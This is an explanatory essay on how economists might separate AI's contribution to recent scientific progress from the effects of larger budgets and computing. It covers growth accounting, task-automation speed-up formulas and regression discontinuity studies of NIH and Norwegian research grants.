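# How much of recent scientific progress is due to AI, and how much to the money and computing spent with it

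## What it means to credit AI with scientific progress

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict the shapes of proteins, search for new materials, write code, analyze data and prove theorems, and governments and companies now credit it with speeding up science as a whole. That credit is hard to check because a laboratory that adopts AI often gets a larger budget, more computing power and new staff at about the same time. Determining how much of an advance AI caused requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, which economists call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers estimate a baseline, the output one should expect from the same resources with no AI.

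### Claims of acceleration

The US government has set a numerical goal for scientific progress with AI. On November 24, 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy connects the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and instruments with AI systems. The department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) says the mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The executive order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), contains neither that target nor a baseline for it. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who directs the mission, has since applied the doubling to R&D spending on science (Axios, *What's next for the Genesis Mission*, 2026) and to the whole trillion-dollar-a-year US research system (Nextgov,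 *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*, 2026).

Productivity is output divided by input, and doubling it could mean reaching twice the 2025 level or twice the level American science would reach in 2035 without the Genesis Mission. The two targets are the same only if productivity would otherwise stay flat. *The Genesis Mission*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes research inputs as growing faster than outputs, which would mean productivity is falling. If it fell by 3 percent a year (an illustrative figure), it would be at 74 percent of its 2025 level after ten years. Compared with that lower level, keeping productivity steady would be a 36 percent gain, and doubling it from 2025 would be a 2.7-fold increase.

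The mission also changes research funding. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists more than $800 million in commitments from partners. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) adds $159 million for 12 projects, in a first-year portfolio of 297. Some of the money for AI comes out of other research. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that the White House would draw the $5 billion from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, when total federal research funding is about to fall. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. A successful Genesis project might have done as well with the money alone, and any estimate of the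 mission's benefits should also count the losses to any projects that lost funding.

Company leaders prefer to forecast AI's contribution in years of progress. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would let biology and medicine make as much progress in 5–10 years as human biologists would have made in 50–100 (quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*). Unlike most forecasters, he names a comparison group, but he does not say how much money, equipment and ordinary software those biologists would have.

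In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gives reasons to think money may matter less than people suppose. He argues that a tiny number of researchers made most of the great discoveries in biology, often the same people repeatedly, and that many of those discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, but took another 25 years to see its use. Successful projects were often scrappy rather than massively funded. If he is right, the baseline is low because the same money without AI would buy few extra discoveries. But he draws his examples from successes and leaves out the low-budget projects that failed. Money can also relieve a shortage of talented people.

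Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, went further in a December 2026 podcast interview. According to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress*, he described a year of AI-assisted research that would rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress, using teams of up to 10,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own), and named computing power as a limit. But a year of progress at 1926 budgets was much smaller than one at today's. Both men are talking about the future. In November 2026 Amodei said that so far "all we have are early results", as Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* reported.

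### Three effects of the same AI system

Suppose a laboratory publishes 10 papers a year on $1 million. It adopts an AI system, describes the system in its next proposal, wins an extra $500,000 a year and then publishes 16 papers a year. These figures are invented, and a real grant may fund more papers or fewer. AI could deserve credit for six papers, three or one, depending on who is asking.

The total effect is the whole difference that AI made, including the money it attracted. If the laboratory would have lost the grant without AI and stayed at 10 papers, the total effect is 16 − 10 = 6 papers. A laboratory director deciding whether to adopt AI is right to care about this number. A science ministry should be more cautious with it, because the funder would have given the $500,000 to another laboratory, and the ministry should subtract the papers that laboratory would have written with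 the money.

The resource-adjusted effect is the gain that remains after subtracting what the extra money and computing would have produced without AI. Suppose a laboratory publishes 10 papers with $1 million and no AI, and 16 papers with $1.5 million and AI. If it would have published 13 papers with $1.5 million and no AI, then AI's effect is 16 − 13 = 3 papers. In this example, a 50 percent larger budget alone brings 30 percent more papers, so the elasticity, the percentage change in output for a one percent change in an input, is about 0.6. The resource-adjusted effect is usually the relevant measure when people argue about whether AI itself has sped up science.

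The baseline of 13 rests on the assumption that the laboratory would spend new money the way it spent the old. With a good statistician and a second sequencing machine, it might have published 15 papers, and AI would then be one paper ahead of the best other use of the same resources. If that plan had yielded 17, AI would be one paper behind, although the total effect and the resource-adjusted effect would both still be positive. Funders care most about the comparison with the best other use, and it is the hardest to make because it depends on projects that nobody ran.

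Much of the confusion about AI in science comes from treating evidence about one of these effects as evidence about another. Anthropic reports, for instance, that AI is helping individual researchers run computational analyses that once required dedicated teams. This is a large resource-adjusted effect only if the researcher and the computing together cost less than the team did. A comparison of Genesis projects with unfunded ones would mix the effect of the AI with the effect of the award.

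### Computing power as rival explanation and as means

Compute, the amount of computing that a piece of research uses, can be measured in processor time, operations or cost. It is hard to hold fixed when estimating AI's contribution, partly because it is a rival explanation for progress. Chemists simulated molecules and meteorologists simulated the atmosphere long before they had today's AI, and both got better results from bigger machines. If a group adopts AI in the year it gains access to a new supercomputer, some of its improvement would have come even without AI, from running the old simulations at a finer resolution. But AI also depends on compute, since a model must be trained and then run before it is useful.

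Statisticians distinguish between a confounder, which influences both who adopts AI and how much they discover, and a mediator, through which AI leads to discovery. An analyst who wants the total effect of AI should hold confounders constant but not mediators. Compute is both. Imagine a group that used 1 million processor-hours a year, all for simulation, and now uses 5 million. Of these, 3 million are for simulation, because the group had planned an expansion anyway, and 2 million are for AI. An analyst who ignores compute will credit AI with the gains from the larger simulations. One who holds compute at the old 1 million leaves the group no hours for AI unless it gives up simulation, and will find an effect near zero. One who compares the group with another that uses all 5 million hours for simulation compares two uses of compute fairly, but no longer measures the total effect of adopting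 AI.

The analyst can avoid this problem by splitting compute by purpose. The 2 million additional simulation hours belong in the baseline, since the group would have had them anyway. The full cost of the 2 million AI hours counts as a cost of AI, and the analyst can then ask what else that money would have bought.

Cost is a better unit here than processor-hours, which are not interchangeable. At an event covered by Nextgov, Gil said the country needs a new generation of AI supercomputers to complement its high-precision simulation machines. But prices can also be misleading. Anthropic gives some researchers free credits to use its models, and these may never appear in a laboratory's accounts. A developer also pays for training once, while each later user pays only for running the model. The marginal cost (what one more use adds) can therefore be tiny even when the average cost, including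 training, is large. The marginal cost is the relevant one for a single laboratory, but judging whether society got its money's worth requires counting the cost of training.

Amodei's and Altman's forecasts are about AI and computing together. Amodei's scenario includes millions of copies of a model running on the hardware that trained it, and Altman's depends on planned data centers. The Department of Energy also expects its doubling to come from AI and advanced computing together. Even if American science met that target on schedule, the result alone would not show how much AI and computing had each contributed.

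### Separating AI from the people who adopt it

Researchers who adopt AI early may already be stronger or richer than the rest, and their head start can then look like an effect of AI. This is called selection. If adopters publish 16 papers and others publish 10, the gap of six combines the effect of AI with whatever gap would have existed anyway. In *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum warn of this kind of selection when they say that uneven access to AI could concentrate influence among researchers who already have resources. They also describe publish-or-perish pressure as a motive for adoption, so some early adopters may already have been trying to publish more. Analysts can compare researchers with the same field, age and publication record, but ambition is harder to match. Assigning the tool at random solves the problem where experimenters can arrange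 it.

Regression discontinuity approximates random assignment without an experiment. A funder scores proposals and pays for those above, say, 70 points. Applicants at 69 and 71 are nearly alike, except that one group got the grant, so a jump in later output at the cutoff is a fair estimate of the grant's effect. The method fails if applicants can nudge their scores over the line or if something else changes at the same score. It also measures the effect only for applicants near the cutoff, and the best laboratories may respond differently. Rejected applicants often find replacement funding elsewhere, which shrinks the measured effect. Applied to a program like Genesis, the method would estimate the combined effect of the award's money, computing and AI. To isolate the effect of AI, a funder would have to allocate the AI tool by score without tying budgets to the score.

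Difference-in-differences compares how a group changed after an event, such as the release of a new AI tool, with how a similar, unaffected group changed over the same period. Suppose the affected laboratories go from 10 papers to 16 while the others go from 8 to 10. The estimated effect is (16 − 10) − (10 − 8) = 4 papers. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the event. Analysts check this assumption by comparing the groups' trends in the years before the event. The laboratory in the earlier example violates it because its grant arrived along with its AI.

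The comparison group must also not have used AI, and such groups are becoming rare. Aiken and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 58 percent of researchers used AI tools, up from 37 percent a year earlier, and MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) describes the use of AI models as growing almost exponentially across nearly all sciences for well over a decade. When the comparison group uses AI too, the estimate of AI's effect is likely to be too small. A study should therefore name the particular AI its comparison group did not use, such as today's language models.

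Economists use the same method on funding shocks, which are sudden changes in research money not caused by the quality of the research. When a shock involves no AI, they can estimate the effect of money alone.

### What the usual measures of output capture

All these designs have to count something, and the choice of what to count can predetermine the result. The executive order requires a yearly report on measurable scientific advances, publications and prototype technologies, but does not define an advance. CSIS treats how to define research output rigorously as an unresolved question.

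The number of papers measures how much researchers write up. AI makes writing up easier, so that number can rise while the number of discoveries stays the same. Counts of experiments have a similar weakness. CSIS describes a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, more than a typical doctoral student would run in four years, but an experiment is closer to an input than to a result.

Citations measure attention from other researchers. They take years to accumulate, citation customs differ between fields, and a paper that uses a fashionable method gets cited by others who use it. A citation advantage for AI papers may therefore partly reflect AI's popularity. Patents are closer to practical use, but they are legal claims to inventions, and companies file many of them to block competitors. Pure mathematics and much basic science hardly appear in patent records.

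A solved problem seems to be the cleanest evidence of progress, especially in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) contrasts a past in which a landmark conjecture was settled perhaps once a decade with ten days in November 2026, when AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The counterfactual is unusually clear in this case, because generations of mathematicians had failed and it is very unlikely that anyone would have found a proof that month without AI. A count of solved problems is weaker evidence, because problems differ enormously in difficulty, people choose which ones to try with AI, and failed attempts, with the compute they used, are rarely counted. VentureBeat's list also includes a candidate framework for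 quantum gravity, which is a proposal and not yet a solution. Most questions in biology or climate science have no moment at which everyone agrees that they are settled.

Approved drugs are closer to what the public wants from research. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) cited a decline in new drug approvals as a sign that science had stalled. But approvals are a very late signal. As Altman acknowledged, a drug candidate that AI found within weeks would still have to go through trials, manufacturing and regulatory clearance. Trials are a bottleneck because AI doesn't speed them up as much as it does the early search for drugs. AI could make that search ten times faster and leave the approval figures unchanged for years. If approvals rose in 2027, most of the increase would come from compounds that chemists had picked out before today's models existed.

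## How output splits between people, money, computing and AI

Economists use growth accounting, a method best known from Robert Solow's 1957 study of the US economy, to estimate how much of the growth in output came from extra inputs, such as people and computers. The growth left over is called the residual. If AI made research more productive than the extra staff and computing alone would have, its effect is in the residual, mixed with the effects of everything else that nobody measured.

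### Staff, compute and the residual

The method starts from a production function, an equation that links output to inputs:

Y = A × L^α × C^β

Y is research output, L is staff and C is compute. The exponents α and β, which economists also call weights, are the elasticities of output to staff and to compute. A stands for everything that makes the same staff and compute more or less productive. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and comparing two dates gives the growth identity:

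growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of L + β × growth of C

The growth of A is the residual, the output growth that the inputs don't explain. Suppose staff grows by 4 percent a year, compute by 10 percent and output by 8 percent, with weights of 0.7 for staff and 0.3 for compute. Staff accounts for 2.8 percentage points of output growth and compute for 3, which leaves 2.2 points for the growth of A.

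For large changes, multiplying growth factors is more accurate than adding percentages. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory adopts AI while its staff grows 1.2 times, its compute 3 times and its output 2.5 times. If staff and compute each have a weight of 0.5, their growth should have multiplied output by 1.2^0.5 × 3^0.5 ≈ 1.9, which leaves a residual of 2.5 / 1.9 ≈ 1.3. If the weights are 0.7 for staff and 0.3 for compute, the inputs account for a factor of only 1.58 and the residual is about 1.6. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so growth can be divided into shares. For the same data, the residual's share is 30 percent with equal weights and 50 percent with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

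Even an exact residual is the product of AI's effect and all other effects, so it does not measure AI alone. If better microscopes and more experienced staff would have raised output 1.2 times anyway, a residual of 1.6 leaves a factor of about 1.3 for AI. If instead the laboratory's questions had become harder, so that the same effort would have yielded only 0.9 times as much, AI's factor is nearly 1.8. The residual also includes any errors in the output measure.

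### Counting money once

A research budget produces research by paying for people and equipment, so it doesn't belong in the equation as a third input, even though AI and money tend to arrive together. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) expresses the budget as spending on machines plus spending on researchers.

Suppose the laboratory in the example used to spend 70 percent of its budget on staff and 30 percent on compute, and prices have not changed. Its budget has then grown by a factor of 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.74. An analyst who adds the budget to the equation with a weight of 0.3 will attribute another factor of 1.74^0.3 ≈ 1.18 to money, and the residual will drop from 1.6 to 1.3. This reduces the share credited to AI only because the analyst has counted staff and compute twice, once directly and once as part of the budget.

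The answer changes a little if the equation uses the budget instead of staff and compute. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a laboratory without AI would have done best to keep the old proportions of staff and compute rather than triple its compute, and 1.74 times the money would have bought 1.74 times the output. Output with AI is therefore 2.5 / 1.74 ≈ 1.4 times what the best other use of the money would have produced, and 1.6 times what the same staff and compute would have produced without AI.

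Falling prices can distort a comparison in dollars. If the price of computing drops by two thirds, the laboratory can triple its compute on the same budget, and an analyst who looks only at the budget will credit AI with the benefit of cheaper chips. Dividing each kind of spending by its own price solves this. Spending that the equation leaves out, such as on microscopes and buildings, needs its own term, or its effect will also be counted in the residual.

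### Research productivity before today's AI

Research would have changed even without AI, and the best evidence on the direction of that change comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). They applied Solow's method to research itself, treating economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity. For the United States, they measured the results of research by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic output that labor and capital do not explain. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing national investment in intellectual property, which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books and films, by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, so a dollar spent on a computer counts the same as a dollar of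 salary.

By this measure, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or by more than 5 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues also looked at narrower cases, to check whether the national figures hid fields where productivity wasn't falling. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year in raising crop yields and at a similar rate in reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85 percent of the companies sampled, by an average of about 10 percent a year, although the company data are weaker.

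The size of the national decline in research productivity depends heavily on one assumption. Bloom and colleagues in effect give researchers an exponent of 1, so that doubling their number should double the rate of growth. Growth fell by less than half, and the rest of the 41-fold drop in productivity comes from the increase in researchers. If additional researchers partly duplicate one another's work, the exponent should be lower. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, collected earlier estimates ranging from 0.10 to 0.85 and used 0.4 in their own calculations. With 0.4, a 23-fold increase in researchers should have raised growth about 3.5 times, so productivity fell roughly sixfold, or 2.5 percent a year, which is half as fast as with an exponent of 1.

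Measured productivity also depends on how output is counted. Bloom and colleagues count percentage improvements, so doubling a thousand transistors counts as much as doubling a billion. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, call this a demanding measure. They point out that new ideas per scientist can rise while productivity measured this way falls, as happened with semiconductors.

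The decline in research productivity changes AI's share considerably for a laboratory that measures its output as a percentage improvement, such as a higher crop yield. Without AI, a fall of 2.5 to 5 percent a year would have lowered the residual to between 0.88 and 0.77 over five years. A measured residual of 1.6 would then mean that AI had multiplied output by 1.8 to 2. This correction would be wrong for a laboratory that counts papers. Research productivity can also rise without AI, as it did slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s.

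### Deep learning and the weight of compute

In the example so far, AI makes staff and compute more productive by the same factor. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that deep learning, the kind of AI that trains large neural networks on data, mainly raises the value of compute. Laboratories then buy more compute per researcher, and research becomes more capital-intensive.

They tested this on computer vision, where researchers report their results and enough detail to estimate the computing used. The data cover about 150 deep learning models from 2012 to 2021 on two standard tests, one for classifying images and one for finding objects in them. The study measured output as each model's improvement over the models its contemporaries used for comparison, on a scale that gives similar credit for going from 80 to 90 percent accuracy and from 90 to 95, since both halve the errors. It counted only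 the computing used in the final training run.

The quality of the research team was the hardest input to measure. Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to turn data about a paper's authors into one number that predicts the paper's citations and the standing of its journal. On papers the network had not seen, this number explained more than 55 percent of the variation in those outcomes, four to five times as much as the usual indicators, such as past citations. They then compared models from the same year, so that all teams could draw on roughly the same existing knowledge.

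With both tests combined, the elasticity was 0.145 to 0.176 for compute and 0.278 to 0.298 for team quality. Ten times the compute went with 40 to 50 percent faster progress. Doubling both compute and team quality went with 34 to 39 percent faster progress, because the two elasticities add up to less than 0.5. Used as weights in the example with 1.2 times the staff and 3 times the compute, they would leave a residual of about 2. They come from progress on vision tests, though, and may not suit a laboratory that measures its output in papers or drugs.

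If research groups spend their money efficiently, compute's share of spending should equal its weight divided by the sum of the weights, which is 29 to 44 percent across versions of the estimate. In American university science and engineering, equipment takes about 6 percent of R&D spending, and up to 15 percent in materials science and physics. The gap is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. Benjamin Jones puts the non-labor share of all R&D, which also includes buildings and materials, at about a third.

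Papers that report their computing may be the ones that used it best, which would make compute look too productive, while leaving out trial runs before the final one adds noise, which would make it look less productive. Vision also has plenty of labeled data, and more compute may help less in fields where data are scarce. Every model in the sample uses deep learning, which is a bigger problem for separating the effect of AI from that of compute. Besiroglu and colleagues compare deep learning with spending patterns in other sciences, but they have no comparison group of vision researchers with the same computers and no deep learning.

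They also estimate what would happen if all American R&D became as capital-intensive as computer vision. In their growth model, faster research makes the economy grow, a bigger economy invests more in research computers, and those speed up research again. Productivity growth would rise to between 2.1 and 2.4 percent a year, compared with an average of 1.2 percent from 1948 to 2021. The calculation assumes that deep learning spreads to every field, and only its weights are measured.

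If AI changes the weights, an analyst has to choose between the old and new ones. Suppose deep learning itself moved them from 0.7 for staff and 0.3 for compute to 0.5 for each. The old weights are right for a baseline without AI, and they give a residual of 1.6. The new weights give a residual of 1.3 because they attribute to compute a further factor of 1.2, which was possible only because of AI.

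### When AI takes over part of the work

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, has since studied the residual by dividing the economy's work into tasks that people or machines perform. In preliminary results from *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that past productivity growth in the United States came largely from better machines. Automation helped mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. But the tasks that people still do hold back the whole economy.

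The simplest version of this idea takes one line of arithmetic. Let a project take one unit of time, and let AI take over a share s of the work and do it a times as fast. The remaining work still takes 1 − s, and AI's part takes s/a. The project as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/a)

If AI does half the work, the whole job can go at most twice as fast, however fast the AI is, because the other half takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

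| Share of the original work that AI takes over | AI 2 times as fast | AI 10 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50 percent | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

An AI that does 90 percent of the work at twice human speed is exactly as useful as one that does half of it at ten times human speed. The same arithmetic applies to whole economies. Agrawal and colleagues cite a calculation by Charles Jones in which output rises by only 50 percent when AI automates all cognitive labor, about a third of GDP, at infinite speed.

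Time can be misleading as a unit because it leaves out the cost of the AI. Suppose AI does half the work of a $100,000 project for a tenth of what people would charge. The project then costs $55,000, and research per dollar rises by a factor of 1.82. If the AI's computing costs as much as people would charge for that work, the project may finish sooner, but research per dollar does not rise. To compare output at equal resources, s should be the share of the original cost that went to the work AI now does, and a the factor by which AI makes that work cheaper.

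Benjamin Jones, who works with costs in this way, shows that the formula is an extreme case that holds when a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, say one data analysis for every experiment. Usually scientists have some room to substitute. If analysis becomes nearly free, they can run a thousand analyses to pick the most promising experiment, which makes each experiment worth more. With the degree of substitution that Jones considers typical, the limit is 1/(1 − s)² instead of 1/(1 − s), so making half of the original spending infinitely productive raises output up to 4 times instead of 2.

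Jones's typical value comes from earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, in which they estimated how team members' contributions combine in hundreds of fields of science and technology. In every field, the weaker contributions counted for more than they would in a simple average. That is good evidence of bottlenecks among people. Jones further assumes that tasks done by AI combine in the same way, and he supports this with examples. For instance, a computer does in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly that much.

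Assuming the same degree of substitution, and that machines and other non-labor inputs take a third of research spending, Jones calculates that progress would be 2.25 times as fast if all those inputs became infinitely productive. If AI improved only half of them, leaving things like telescopes and buildings unchanged, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. If all non-labor inputs were infinitely productive and infinitely capable AI also did a quarter of what researchers do now, progress could be 4 times as fast, and if it did 90 percent, 225 times as fast. Amodei's vision of millions of AI geniuses in a data center would therefore fall short of a tenfold speed-up if more than half of researchers' tasks could not be done on a computer.

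These are initial speed-ups. In fields where ideas get harder to find, researchers who work faster reach the hard ideas sooner, so part of the gain in the growth rate fades.

### Where the speed-up formula fails

The formula assumes that AI leaves the rest of the work unchanged, but AI does change it in a model of science by Agrawal and colleagues. They divide research into four stages (finding a question, finding an idea, finding a design to test, and testing it) and multiply the productivities of the stages. If AI improves the designs, every test yields more, even if AI does none of the testing.

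Suppose a team takes 50 days to choose 100 molecules and 50 days to test them, and finds one that works. If AI chooses the molecules instantly, the team finds a working one every 50 days, twice as fast as before. If AI also chooses so well that 20 tests are enough, testing takes 10 days and the team is ten times as fast. The formula with s = 0.5 allows at most a twofold speedup because it doesn't account for AI making most of the tests unnecessary.

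The formula also fails when AI opens new tasks. A biology group without a programmer may never have run simulations. If AI lets it start, simulation took up none of its original time, so the formula gives a speed-up of 1, although the group now does research it could not do before. Agrawal and colleagues describe AI as opening a task when it lowers the skill the task requires, so more scientists can take part, and as closing one when only specialists can use the AI well. Closing a task can leave too few people at some stage of research and slow the whole field.

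New tasks, such as checking what AI produces, can also reduce the gain, because the time they take is added to the denominator of the formula. If AI does half the work ten times as fast but checking takes a fifth of the original total time, the speed-up falls from 1.82 to 1 / (0.55 + 0.2) ≈ 1.33. In a comment on Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall gives particle physics as a precedent, since computers transformed some of its central tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones.

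Finally, s has to be the tasks' share of working time before AI, which is hard to reconstruct afterwards. Take a scientist who spends half of today's working hours on tasks that AI makes ten times as fast. Putting s = 0.5 into the formula gives 1.82. But each of those hours replaces ten hours of the old work, so a day now holds 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 times as much work as before. That higher figure overstates the gain if much of the work is extra analysis that wouldn't have been worth doing without AI.

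## What a research grant buys, measured at the funding cutoff

Any estimate of scientific progress without AI depends on what extra money does for research. Regression discontinuity studies estimate this by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The grants in the main studies date from 1980 to 2018, so the results reflect the effect of money with little or no help from today's AI.

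### From review scores to an effect

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, reviewers rate each proposal from 1 (best) to 5, and the agency averages the ratings and multiplies by 100. Each NIH institute then funds proposals in order from the lowest score until its money for that round runs out. The cutoff is the score of the last proposal funded. Nobody knows the cutoff until all the proposals are scored, so applicants cannot aim for it.

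The best-known study of these grants is *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007). Jacob and Lefgren subtracted each institute's cutoff from its applicants' scores, which put every cutoff at zero and let them pool many institutes and years. They checked that the chance of funding jumped at zero, fitted a smooth curve to the applicants' later output, and measured any break in the curve there. More productive researchers tend to write better proposals, but this should make output change only gradually with the score, so a sudden break at zero should come only from the grant.

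If an institute followed the scores strictly, the calculation would end there. Should applicants just short of the line publish 14 papers and those just inside it 15, the grant is worth one paper. In practice, directors sometimes pass over a good score to fund a worse one that suits their priorities, and rejected researchers revise their proposals and win later. The fuzzy version of the method corrects for this by dividing one jump by the other:

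effect of a grant = jump in output / jump in the share of applicants funded

Suppose 40 percent of applicants just below the funding cutoff end up with the grant anyway, compared with 80 percent of those just above it, and average output per applicant rises from 14.0 papers below the cutoff to 14.4 above it. For every 100 applicants, crossing the cutoff adds 40 grants and 40 papers, so each grant adds one paper.

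Dividing by a small number also magnifies chance differences. For NIH research grants, so many rejected applicants succeeded on a later attempt that landing on the funded side of the cutoff raised the eventual chance of funding by only 16 percentage points. A chance difference of 0.1 papers between the two sides would change the estimate by 0.1 / 0.16 ≈ 0.6 papers. To gain precision, Jacob and Lefgren also used the change in the curve's slope at the cutoff, which makes the result depend more on choosing the right curve.

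### One more paper for $1.7 million

Jacob and Lefgren had records of successful and unsuccessful NIH applications from 1980 to 2000. Publication databases identified authors only by last name and initials, so Jacob and Lefgren kept applicants with uncommon last names. That left 54,742 applications for standard research grants, which averaged $1.7 million, and 13,462 for postdoctoral fellowships, which pay young scientists a stipend for up to three years.

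Winning a research grant was associated with 1.18 more papers over the next five years, on top of the roughly 14 that a rejected applicant published. Jacob and Lefgren round this to one paper, a rise of 7 percent. The raw gap between winners and losers was larger because of selection, at 2.58 papers, and more than half of it disappeared once they accounted for the review score, the researcher's background and earlier publications.

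The 7 percent comes from this ordinary regression, not from the comparison at the cutoff. The discontinuity estimate is 0.85 papers, with a 95 percent interval from −1.07 to 2.77. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, but hardly with a gain of more than about 19 percent. The estimate also depends on the curve fitted to the data, falling to −0.26 papers with a straight line and rising to 1.49 with a fourth-degree polynomial.

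A standard check on the method is to look for a jump at the cutoff in something the grant could not have changed, such as papers published before the application. The grant data did not pass this check cleanly. Applicants who won because they scored just inside the cutoff had published about 5.5 fewer papers in the previous ten years than comparable applicants who missed it, against an average of almost 25. The winners were probably somewhat less productive to begin with, which would make the 0.85 estimate too low. Jacob and Lefgren treat the discontinuity estimate as a lower bound and the ordinary regression, which probably still contains some selection, as an upper bound. Those bounds are rough because the estimate changes so much with the fitted curve, but none of the versions they report shows a large gain in papers.

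Fellowships increased output much more per dollar. They added 0.86 papers to a baseline of 4.6, an increase of about 20 percent, at annual stipends of $35,000 to $50,000 in 2003.

### Where rejected applicants find money

Jacob and Lefgren attribute the small effect of research grants to replacement funding. A researcher whom the NIH turns down can apply to another agency, draw on the university's own funds or join a colleague who has a grant. In their model, many funders compete to support the same promising people and know who already has money. A researcher who loses one grant then gets money from another funder, so the measured effect is close to zero even if money is very productive.

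The estimated price of an extra paper depends on how much of the grant money rejected applicants replaced from other sources. If they replaced none, dividing $1.7 million by 1.18 extra papers gives $1.4 million per paper. If they replaced 80 percent (an invented figure), the two groups' funding would differ by only $340,000, and an extra paper would cost about $290,000. In that case, using $1.4 million as the baseline for an AI project would greatly underestimate what the project's budget could have bought without AI.

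To test the explanation, Jacob and Lefgren read the acknowledgments in 840 papers that applicants had published three to five years after applying. Winners' papers were 18 percentage points more likely to list NIH money. But 82 percent of rejected applicants' papers listed at least one source of funding, and winners' papers were only one point more likely to do so.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because a project that ended for lack of money leaves no paper to check. The acknowledgments show how many funders a paper had, but not how much each one paid. The only replacement that Jacob and Lefgren could measure in dollars was tiny, a drop of about $22,000 in National Science Foundation money. The results are consistent with replacement funding, but also with an established laboratory getting little out of its next $1.7 million. Fellowships have a larger effect, which could be because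 young scientists have fewer other sources of money or because money matters more early in a career.

Better evidence comes from places where scientists who missed out on a grant could hardly replace it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an emergency program gave grants to over 28,000 of its scientists. The economist Ina Ganguli found that the grants more than doubled publications and kept scientists in research.

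### Norway and open-ended programs

Finding other funding should also be harder in Norway, where a single agency, the Research Council, is the main funder in every field. Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani (2023), in *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines*, studied 6,665 researchers who applied to it up to 2018. Crossing the funding cutoff raised the chance of funding by about 22 percentage points. They found that a grant added 5.1 articles to a baseline of 9.1 in the period two to four years after the application, a 57 percent increase.

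That figure shrinks to 1.2 articles, no longer distinguishable from zero, when Adda and colleagues compare only researchers who applied in the same year. They prefer the larger figure and point out that applicants from 2014 alone also show gains, although that group is small and its estimates vary widely. But the smaller figure is hard to dismiss, because if success rates and publication counts both change over time, pooling years can make a good year look like the effect of a grant. Jacob and Lefgren's estimates already account for differences between years.

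The table puts the discontinuity estimates on one scale by dividing each one, and its margin of error, by what unfunded applicants published.

| Grant | Papers without the grant | Extra papers | Gain in percent (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH research grant, Jacob and Lefgren | 14.5 in five years | 0.85 | 6 (−7 to 19) |
| NIH fellowship, Jacob and Lefgren | 4.6 in five years | 0.86 | 19 (1 to 36) |
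| Norwegian grant, all years pooled, Adda and colleagues | 9.1 in three years | 5.1 | 57 (13 to 100) |
| Norwegian grant, same application year, Adda and colleagues | 9.1 in three years | 1.2 | 14 (−28 to 55) |

The estimate of AI's contribution depends heavily on which of these numbers is used. Take the laboratory that went from 10 papers to 16 when it adopted AI and its budget grew by half. Neither study reports whole budgets, so we assume that a typical grant doubles a laboratory's budget. A gain of 7 percent then means an elasticity of about 0.1, and the extra money alone would have brought the laboratory to 10.4 papers. AI would account for 5.6 of the six additional papers. A gain of 57 percent means an elasticity of about 0.65, and AI would account for three.

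A program's design may matter as well as its size. Adda and colleagues compared the Research Council's open calls, which accept any topic and select for excellence, with calls on set themes. A grant added 6.6 articles in the open calls and 4.3 in the themed calls, a difference that could be due to chance. When they weighted publications by the journal's influence, the open calls had about twice the effect, and that difference was statistically significant. These comparisons pool all the years, so they have the same weakness as the 57 percent figure.

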